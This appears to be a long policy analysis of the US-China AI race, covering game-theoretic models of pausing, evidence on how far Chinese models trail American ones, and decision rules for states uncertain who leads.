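Paying the follower not to race often wouldn't work as well as sharing technology with it. The gap would grow until the follower was too far behind to compete, and the leader could then stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it would start racing before it lost its chance. The leader can foresee that too, and may never offer the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

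Whether rivals can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind drops out or takes the deal. If they bring more, the follower would keep racing however far behind it was, and a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

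Higher stakes can make a deal easier. In the same example, if the yearly harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, no gap makes a deal possible, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give something up to avoid it.

The deal can also survive some secrecy. A follower might do research in secret while accepting the leader's help, but it has little reason to do so if the final breakthrough is a long way off or if accidents are likely and damaging. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand one over at regular intervals. But a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may run out of them to hand over, and the deal then collapses even though nobody has cheated.

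The nuclear precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty to stop the spread, but countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't. Several of the objectors could have built one within a decade. Starting in the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft, adding guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

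It is uncertain how much of this is due to the bargain. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. They also acknowledge a historian's argument that the United States never saw the treaty as a trade. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

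The superpowers also had the bomb by then, so they weren't asking anyone to let them finish first. A follower in an AI race would be agreeing to certain defeat in return for some of the leader's technology. Stafford and Trager's model includes a cost of losing, but the follower in it can't attack. If a follower thought defeat would threaten its survival, it might accept the technology for a while and then strike when the leader got close to winning.

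### Can a state see that its rival has stopped?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask when two rivals would stop without enforcement. They model firms, but say the model may also apply to the United States and China.

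Each firm in the model develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Until both firms stop, there is a danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on how advanced the leading technology is.

A firm with nothing to fear from its rival's next move should continue as long as the growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. In one example, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year by continuing. The risk of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year, so it reaches 0.8 after 3.5 years. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither continues beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will no longer need to keep up and will stop too.

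The stopping time also has a minimum, because even a firm whose rival had made no progress would continue for 1.9 years. In every equilibrium, the leading technology therefore stops advancing between 1.9 and 3.5 years after the start. Competition can push it well past the point where a monopolist would have stopped, but not to the point where disaster is certain.

This changes if the monitoring lag is long. A firm that stops falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival hasn't noticed and keeps going. In another example, development has already become so dangerous that a disaster would come after a year on average. Both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium unless the average lag is more than 15 years. Above that, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing until disaster. The limit is so high because the race is worth almost nothing to the firms, so each would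 stop for even a small chance that its rival will notice in time.

Even when a race has to end, firms may wait for each other to stop, because each would like to stop second, after a little extra progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag.

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival would stop under the right conditions. Suppose instead that some firms would never stop, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger. With the same numbers and an average lag of two years, the outcome depends on how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

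| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop immediately, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms may still race until disaster, but this becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing to stop, two willing firms fail to stop at most about 4% of the time. The required levels of trust are low only because the danger is extreme. If the danger were 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm would need to be at least 38% sure that its rival was willing for stopping first to be worthwhile.

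When trust is low, faster detection can do harm before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection lag is three years, both can stop on an agreed date. If the lag is one year, they always race until disaster. If it is three months, stopping becomes possible again, although two willing firms may still fail to stop in up to 56% of cases.

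A firm can break an agreement to stop together by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped. When news travels slowly, this is a bad idea, because a disaster may come while the firm waits for confirmation. When news travels faster, the wait is shorter and less risky, so each firm waits and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news travels very fast, since the firm can then hope that its rival will soon see it and follow.

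A government negotiating a pause could therefore make matters worse by modestly improving its intelligence. However, the range of improvements that do harm is fairly narrow in this example, and it disappears if trust is high enough. If there is an even chance that the rival is willing, faster detection only helps.

The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider technology that remains dangerous after everyone has stopped. The firms then care about how much danger further progress would add, so a danger that is severe but does not grow with progress gives them no reason to stop. Making the danger uniformly worse can prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

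### Can a state see that its rival has sped up?

A real pause needn't be permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so firms can avoid all danger by "pacing", which means moving at the same speed as that research.

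To see where the three levels of risk come from, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. A firm that paces itself to do safety research develops at half speed, so each year of racing adds half a year more progress than a year of pacing.

- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 5% a year (half of 20 − 10). When the danger of racing is below 5% a year, they prefer racing even to an agreement that both would keep.
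- If a firm slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races, it gives up 10% a year (half of 20). When the danger is between 5% and 10%, both prefer pacing together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will always race.
- When the danger is above 10%, a firm would rather slow down than race alongside such a rival, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety research lowers both limits because there is less to gain by moving faster than it does. At three-quarters of full speed, the limits would be 2.5% and 5%.

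Pacing can require a firm that starts ahead to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and then both firms keep pace with safety research. The leader will accept this if safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise it prefers to keep its lead despite the danger. This is nearly the reverse of Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the follower stops and the leader keeps its advantage.

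AI companies can hide some of their progress because the systems in their laboratories are more advanced than the ones they have released. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races for two years, while its rival keeps to the slower pace, gains a lead worth one year of full-speed progress before the rival can react. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't catch up.

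The longest lag that still allows both firms to pace depends on the danger. With the same profit figures, a discount rate of 15% a year and a constant danger whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, it works out as follows:

| Danger of racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
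| 10% or more | Any lag |

A few months of secrecy can destroy pacing when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten that period by letting outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, track their unreleased systems.

In this model a shorter lag never hurts, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can. The likely reason is that the firms here start out pacing and each watches for signs that the other has begun to cheat, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* start out racing and each wants proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. Governments that agree on restraint before a race begins should therefore gain more from partial monitoring than governments trying to end one.

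Applying either paper's results about firms to states is a large step, because neither model has a point at which one side wins the race. A firm that cheats earns higher profits for as long as it survives, but it never gains the power to stop its rival from responding. If a state expected a secret sprint to give it a decisive weapon, only a threat to stop the project before it was finished would deter that state.

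States can also hide their work for longer than companies can. A company has to release a system to sell it, which limits how long it can profitably keep its progress secret, but a government can keep a finished weapon secret, as South Africa did for about 14 years.

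## How firmly can a government know who leads in AI?

Companies build most of the advanced AI systems and sell or publish many of them, so anyone can test American and Chinese models side by side. Nobody could compare rival missiles this way in the 1950s. In late 2026 most of these tests put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. But the estimates run from a few weeks to a year, and nearly all cover only released models.

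### How many months behind?

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month lag means the newest Chinese model does about as well as the best American model did seven months earlier.

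These figures are less exact than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2, both from December 2025, score 152.0 and 144.6, a gap of 7.4 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out, so the gap equals a little over six months of progress. But each score has a margin of error, and if the two errors are independent, the gap could plausibly be anything from 3 to 14 points, or from about three months to a year.

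A lead can also look larger in points than in months. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. Yet the average gap was 8 points, which is seven months of progress at the usual rate, probably because the best score rises in jumps. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the record rose from 169 to 174 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is four months' worth of progress in a day, though no Chinese developer had slowed down.

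News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower six months earlier.

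Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. These are the scores of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, on five tests that the American government ran:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3% | 89.6% |
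| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On the first two tests, both models score close to the maximum, so a large gap can't appear. On the last two, the American model scores roughly two to three times as high.

### What government testers found

Those scores come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The lag is therefore six months overall and four months in cyber attacks. In April, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

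CAISI has private tests, which public rankings lack. A developer may train a model on questions from a public test, deliberately or not, and so raise its score without making it more capable. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the program-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

The sharpest disagreement came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The story in Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), appeared the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces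 AI gap with U.S.*

A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks involving a browser component, K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

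Both results can be right, because writing answers that people like is a different skill from breaking into networks. The testers ran only a few cyber tests, so they couldn't determine how K3 compares overall.

CAISI isn't neutral either, since its parent agency, NIST, gives it a role in advancing American leadership in AI. But it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly, and UK AISI gets similar results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that in July UK AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

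A government may also withhold what it learns. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months.

### Chips, money and users

The American lead looks much larger in computing power than in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would reach today's American level in a little over two years, which puts China roughly two years behind in computing, compared with roughly half a year in models. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while Chinese developers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, partly by learning from American models.

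A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it. Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Raw speed is also an incomplete measure, since a new chip may run trained models far better than its speed suggests.

Spending is harder to compare. Caixin Global reports a Stanford count of $285.9 billion in private investment in American AI, but private figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (Mazarr, 2026) cites an estimate of $52 billion for China's national research budget across all fields in 2024, with large subsidies on top. Money is also an imperfect guide to capability. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet in June 2026 it released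 what CAISI considers probably the best open-weight model at that date.

A country with less advanced models can still lead in adoption if its models are cheaper. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China three to 12 months behind the United States. It also finds that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than American ones on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, and that the low prices have attracted many users, according to a translation on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). Adoption is hard to measure, because nobody can count the copies that people run on their own machines. Still, Mazarr sees the rivalry as a contest for influence over the world's technology networks, and if that is right, adoption is a better indicator of who leads than any test score.

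### What the comparisons miss

Published comparisons go by release dates, but a company can finish a model months before releasing it. Allowing for this,

real gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

where the delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, works through a case from April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had just matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the commenter guessed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. On those assumptions the real gap was about six months. If Moonshot was also holding back something better, it was smaller.

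The US government has access to some of the models that American companies haven't released. CAISI tested Mythos Preview when the public couldn't use it, but had to download the public version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The Chinese government presumably has better access to unreleased Chinese models than to American ones. Each government may therefore count its own country's unreleased models and miss its rival's, which would make both too optimistic about their positions.

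The lag is harder to interpret when a follower uses *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A follower that relies on this method can stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cybersecurity results.

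Better evidence may soon be available. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If the Chinese lag grows as distillation gets harder, distillation was probably keeping it short. But on 19 November the United States also restricted Chinese access to computing power abroad, so the two effects will be difficult to tell apart.

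A new method can change what all these measures mean. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead had rested largely on computing power until then, and that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. Reasoning models also improved faster. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a gap of 8 points would mean a lead of 16 months at the old rate and seven months at the new one. In November 2026 Z.ai said a new design let its GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. If that is true, counting China's chips would understate what China can do with them.

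There is almost no public evidence on secret state programmes. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the United States start a programme for AGI like the Manhattan Project, but this doesn't show that such a programme exists. Outsiders would be most likely to miss a project that built on a company's finished model instead of training one from scratch.

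### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that the best released American models are more capable overall than the best released Chinese ones. Epoch AI and CAISI both find this using different sets of tests, and the British cyber results point the same way. "Four to eight months" is a fair summary of the 2026 estimates of the American lead, though they don't all measure the same thing. There is also clearly far more computing power in the United States than in China, and $3 billion of smuggled chips is too little to change that.

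The direction of change is less certain. UK AISI's figures are good evidence that the gap in cyber skills narrowed up to July. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tests, but it used a different index, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of nine months as a warning about what may happen.

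The claim that China has caught up rests mostly on public rankings, and the harder tests contradict it. Confident statements about who will build some future system first have even less support, because the outcome depends on unreleased models and on methods nobody has invented yet.

### Is there a finish line?

The value of a six-month lead depends on what happens at the end of it. Some researchers expect AI systems to become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think the world will likely see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

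At ten times the normal pace, a leader that crossed the threshold six months before the follower would make what used to be five years of progress before the follower's own acceleration began. A three-month lag would be worth two and a half years, and a 12-month lag ten years. The present uncertainty about the lag would therefore matter a great deal. Unreleased models would too, because a laboratory could cross the threshold without telling anyone.

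Arbel and Tokson think the AI race has no finish line. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They admit that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

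They also doubt that self-improvement would give a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity. China may be better placed on electricity, since in 2024 it added generating capacity equal to about a third of the American grid (they mistakenly say more than the whole grid). Mazarr similarly sees no clear threshold for success in technology competition as a whole, and thinks a skilled second mover can take over markets where the technology is already widely available.

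On this view, a six-month lead gives the leader six months of better products before its rival matches them. Whether the lead is three months or 12 affects profits more than the balance of power.

The argument from copying is strongest for systems that companies release. DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that o1 worked. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own research would give rivals no answers to train on and no proof that the method worked, though they could still steal the system or hire the laboratory's researchers. Quick copying also wouldn't be enough by itself to keep rivals close if progress sped up. If progress became ten times as fast, a follower four months behind would be more than three years behind at the old pace. So the case against a finish line also depends on doubts about acceleration, which no current measure of the gap can settle.

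### What the two governments do

American officials often speak as if it were clear who leads in AI. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. His reasoning differs from the simplest models of a truce, in which a confident leader has the least reason to agree to one, but he may have meant that a leader can set the terms.

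Their policy suggests less confidence. The rule of 19 November requires licences that limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. But controls also give Chinese developers more reason to copy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers, partly to make up for scarce chips.

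The American and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI's risks in September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios reported that after a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

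An incident channel is useful whoever is ahead, so the two governments can set one up without agreeing on who that is. A limit on how capable AI systems may become would be much harder to negotiate, because each government would want to know which side the limit would hold back.

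## What should a state do when it cannot tell?

A government usually has to choose before it knows who is ahead, and it can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because its rival keeps working. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the downsides of each choice and on what the rival would accept. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

### One state, three choices

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −60, an agreed slowdown is worth 10, and racing costs 20. If p is the state's chance of winning, racing is worth

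100p − 60(1 − p) − 20 = 160p − 80

Sabotage lowers the state's payoff by 15. Half the time it restores the status quo, which is worth 0, and half the time it leads to a clash, which is worth −50. Its average value is therefore −15 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−50) = −40, whatever p is.

The state can also offer to cooperate. The rival accepts with probability q. If it refuses, the state has fallen too far behind to catch up, and it loses. The offer is worth

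10q − 60(1 − q) = 70q − 60

| Chance that the rival accepts (q) | Value of an offer | Value of sabotage | Best choice if p is low | Race if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −18 | −40 | Cooperate | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −46 | −40 | Sabotage | 0.25 |

The last column comes from setting 160p − 80 equal to the better of the other two values. For q = 0.6, this gives p = 62/160, or about 0.39. For q = 0.2, it gives p = 40/160, or 0.25. A state with a 30% chance of winning should therefore cooperate with a fairly willing rival (q = 0.6) and race against an unwilling one (q = 0.2).

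### What it would be worth to know

Now suppose the state doesn't know p. It thinks p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1, which averages 0.4, and q is 0.6. Racing is worth 160 × 0.4 − 80 = −16 and an offer is worth −18, so the state races. The decision is very close, since the offer would be better if q were above 0.63.

The *value of information* is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves if it learns something before choosing. *The Value of Information in War* credits the idea to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who introduced it in 1966. A state that learned p in advance at no cost would race if p were 0.7, for a result of 32, and cooperate if p were 0.1, for a result of −18. The average is 7, compared with −16 if the state doesn't know p. The knowledge is therefore worth 7 − (−16) = 23, which is more than the whole cost of racing.

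A state that learns p only by racing has already spent the 20. If p is 0.7, it carries on and still gets 32. If p is 0.1, it makes an offer and gets −18 − 20 = −38, which beats the −64 it would get by carrying on. The average is −3, compared with −16 if it carried on in both cases, so late knowledge is worth 13.

Racing may also have alarmed the rival and cut q to 0.2. If the state then learns that p is 0.1, it has three poor choices:

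- An offer is worth −46 − 20 = −66.
- Carrying on is worth −64.
- Sabotage is worth −40 − 20 = −60.

It chooses sabotage, although it would have chosen cooperation if it had known earlier. The average of 32 and −60 is −14, so the knowledge is now worth only 2.

These results depend on the size of the prize. CNAS (2026), the think tank behind *Red Lines*, argues that a state that built AGI first wouldn't automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If winning is worth 50 instead of 100, racing is worth 110p − 80. Racing blind is then worth −36, so the state should make the offer, which is worth −18. Racing to find out would also be worse than the offer, averaging −20.5 even if the rival were not alarmed.

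A state can therefore benefit from studying the prize as well as the rival. Suppose p is known to be 0.4, but winning is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50. Racing is worth 4 in the first case and −36 in the second, an average of −16. A state that knew the size of the prize would race for the large one and make an offer otherwise, which raises the average to −7, so the knowledge is worth 9. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on competition over AGI in which participants wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

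### When it is better not to know

Free information can hurt a player in a game, though it can't hurt someone deciding alone, who can always ignore it. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) shows that information can benefit every player, only the player who receives it, only a player who doesn't, or nobody. Game Theory 101 explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible, and that private knowledge can destroy that credibility.

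Suppose q is 0.9 in the example. A state that doesn't know p makes an offer, which is worth 70 × 0.9 − 60 = 3. If it secretly learns p, it races when p is 0.7 and makes the offer when p is 0.1, for an average of 17.5.

But if the rival knows that the state has found out, it will realise that the state would only make an offer if it were behind, and q might fall to 0.2. A state that is behind then prefers sabotage, which is worth −40, and the average of 32 and −40 is −4. The state would have been 7 better off if it had never looked. It can't fix this by promising to make the offer whatever it learns, because at 0.7 it would rather race.

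A government that plans both to assess its rival and to negotiate may therefore do better to negotiate first. But it might then give up a large lead without knowing it had one.

### Spending in stages

A state can try to learn its chances before spending the full amount by starting with a pilot project. Suppose the first 5 of the 20 funds a pilot that reveals p. The state then spends the other 15 if p is 0.7 and makes an offer if p is 0.1. It gets 32 in the first case and −18 − 5 = −23 in the second, for an average of 4.5, which is nearly as good as learning p for free.

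In economics, a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Lukach, Kort and Plasmans (2002) apply this idea in *Strategic Dynamic R&D Investments* to two competing firms whose research has an exploratory stage and then a second stage. Allowing for this option lets a firm take on larger projects when uncertainty is high, presumably because it can stop if the exploration goes badly.

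But small projects usually teach a state little, as the earlier arithmetic on failed experiments showed. If the pilot gives the right answer 75% of the time, the plan is worth −7.5. At 60%, it is worth −14.7, barely better than racing without a pilot. If such a weak pilot also alarmed the rival enough to cut q from 0.6 to 0.5, the state would race whatever the pilot showed, so the information would be worth nothing.

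A pilot is therefore most useful when a single question could settle the matter and costs little to answer. In 1940, for example, the answer to how much uranium-235 made a critical mass nearly settled the matter. A pilot is much less useful when the question is whether a giant plant will work.

### Waiting when a rival may move first

A state can sometimes learn more by waiting. Suppose the state in the example could learn p simply by waiting a year, but its rival would win during that year with probability s. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − s) − 60s, which is better than racing without knowing p as long as s is below 34%.

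With a rival, s depends on what each side expects the other to do. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), two firms can each pay a fixed sum to start research on the same patent. The patent's value drifts up and down at random. A firm that starts can't withdraw and has a constant chance per year of making the discovery.

A firm with no rival should wait to start until the patent is worth well over the break-even amount, since its value might still fall. If it has a rival, each firm wants to start just before the other, and the fear of being second can remove most of the benefit of waiting.

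Weeds found that the opposite can also happen. Once one firm starts, the other has less reason to wait, because the first may soon win the patent. The first firm therefore gains only a short head start before its rival joins the race. If both firms foresee this, both may wait longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one begins the final sprint.

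Weeds' formulas show how the outcome can change. Suppose the interest rate is 4% a year, the chance of discovery is 0.2 a year for each active firm, and the patent's value does not trend up or down. The figures below give the patent value at which a firm starts, as a multiple of the cost of starting.

| Typical yearly change in value | No rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
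| 20% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

A firm with no rival breaks even at 1.2. When the value is fairly stable, the first of two rivals therefore starts almost as soon as research could break even. When the value is very unstable, both wait until it is nearly twice as high as a lone firm would require. Rushing to start is also an equilibrium then, but Weeds expects firms to settle on waiting because both do better.

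Two firms that planned together would follow a third pattern, starting one project fairly early and holding the other back until the patent was worth much more. Rival states would find this hard to copy because one of them would have to agree to go second.

*Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds, 2002), a later guide for managers, bases its advice on whether the advantage of going first lasts and how fast the rival will respond. Waiting is reasonable if the advantage is temporary and the rival would follow quickly, but dangerous if the advantage lasts or if an early start would deter the rival. The case for waiting is stronger still if the pioneer's work shows others what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 probably did for DeepSeek.

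States have less reason to feel safe while they wait than the firms in Weeds' model do. Each firm sees the other start, and experience doesn't improve a firm's chance of discovery. Weeds notes that if experience did help, the first firm's advantage would be permanent and the pressure to start early would be stronger. The model also assumes that firms learn the patent's value by watching it change, whereas a state that waits may learn nothing about its own ability to build the technology.

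Investing in small steps doesn't necessarily remove the pressure either. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds equilibria in which competition reduces the value of waiting by different amounts. In the extreme case, competition eliminates any expected profit from investing.

### Choosing the least regret

So far the state has put odds on being ahead. If it has no basis for any odds, it can use *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. With q = 0.6, the regrets are:

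| | If p is 0.7 | If p is 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Cooperate | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Sabotage | 72 | 22 | 72 |

Racing wins narrowly. A state that looked only at the worst outcome would cooperate instead, because −18 is better than −64.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores evidence. If intelligence reports made the state 90% sure that it was behind, its average chance of winning would be 16% and racing would be worth −54. But the table of regrets would be the same, so the rule would still favour racing.

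The rule can also give a different answer when the state gains an option it wouldn't take. Suppose the rival offers to share its technology if the state gives up its own project, and accepting is worth −10 to a state that is behind and −40 to one that is ahead. The largest regret from accepting is 72, so the state declines. But the offer raises the largest regret from racing to 54, so the state now cooperates.

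This is a particular problem when decisions come in sequence. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) point out that it isn't clear whether lost opportunities should still count. A government that lost the chance of a deal by racing would have to decide whether to measure its remaining choices against that deal.

Another approach is to look for a plan that does tolerably well in many possible futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes a method that uses computers to test plans against a wide range of futures instead of trying to predict which will happen. In the example, a state that wanted never to expect less than −20 would cooperate. But if q were just below 0.57, cooperation would fail this test too. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a slightly different minimum can change the decision. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and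 Thorstad 2022) examines the philosophical challenges to this way of choosing.

### Making defeat less costly

A state can also reduce how much depends on whether it can win. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win an all-out race to AGI or slow it down.

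Suppose such measures raise the value of losing from −60 to −30. Racing is then worth 130p − 50, and an offer with q = 0.6 is worth −6. The state that doesn't know p now gets 2 from racing instead of −16, so the measures are worth 18 to it. The value of knowing p in advance falls from 23 to 15.5.

The measures also remove the temptation to sabotage. Even if q is only 0.2, an offer is worth −22, well above −40. This is probably the best argument for the strategy, because a follower that can tolerate defeat has less reason to attack.

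This strategy depends on whether any defence would work. If superintelligence would let its owner overcome every defence, losing would still be worth −60 and the state would have wasted its money. The strategy is therefore a bet that superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, but a state can make that bet without knowing who is ahead.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

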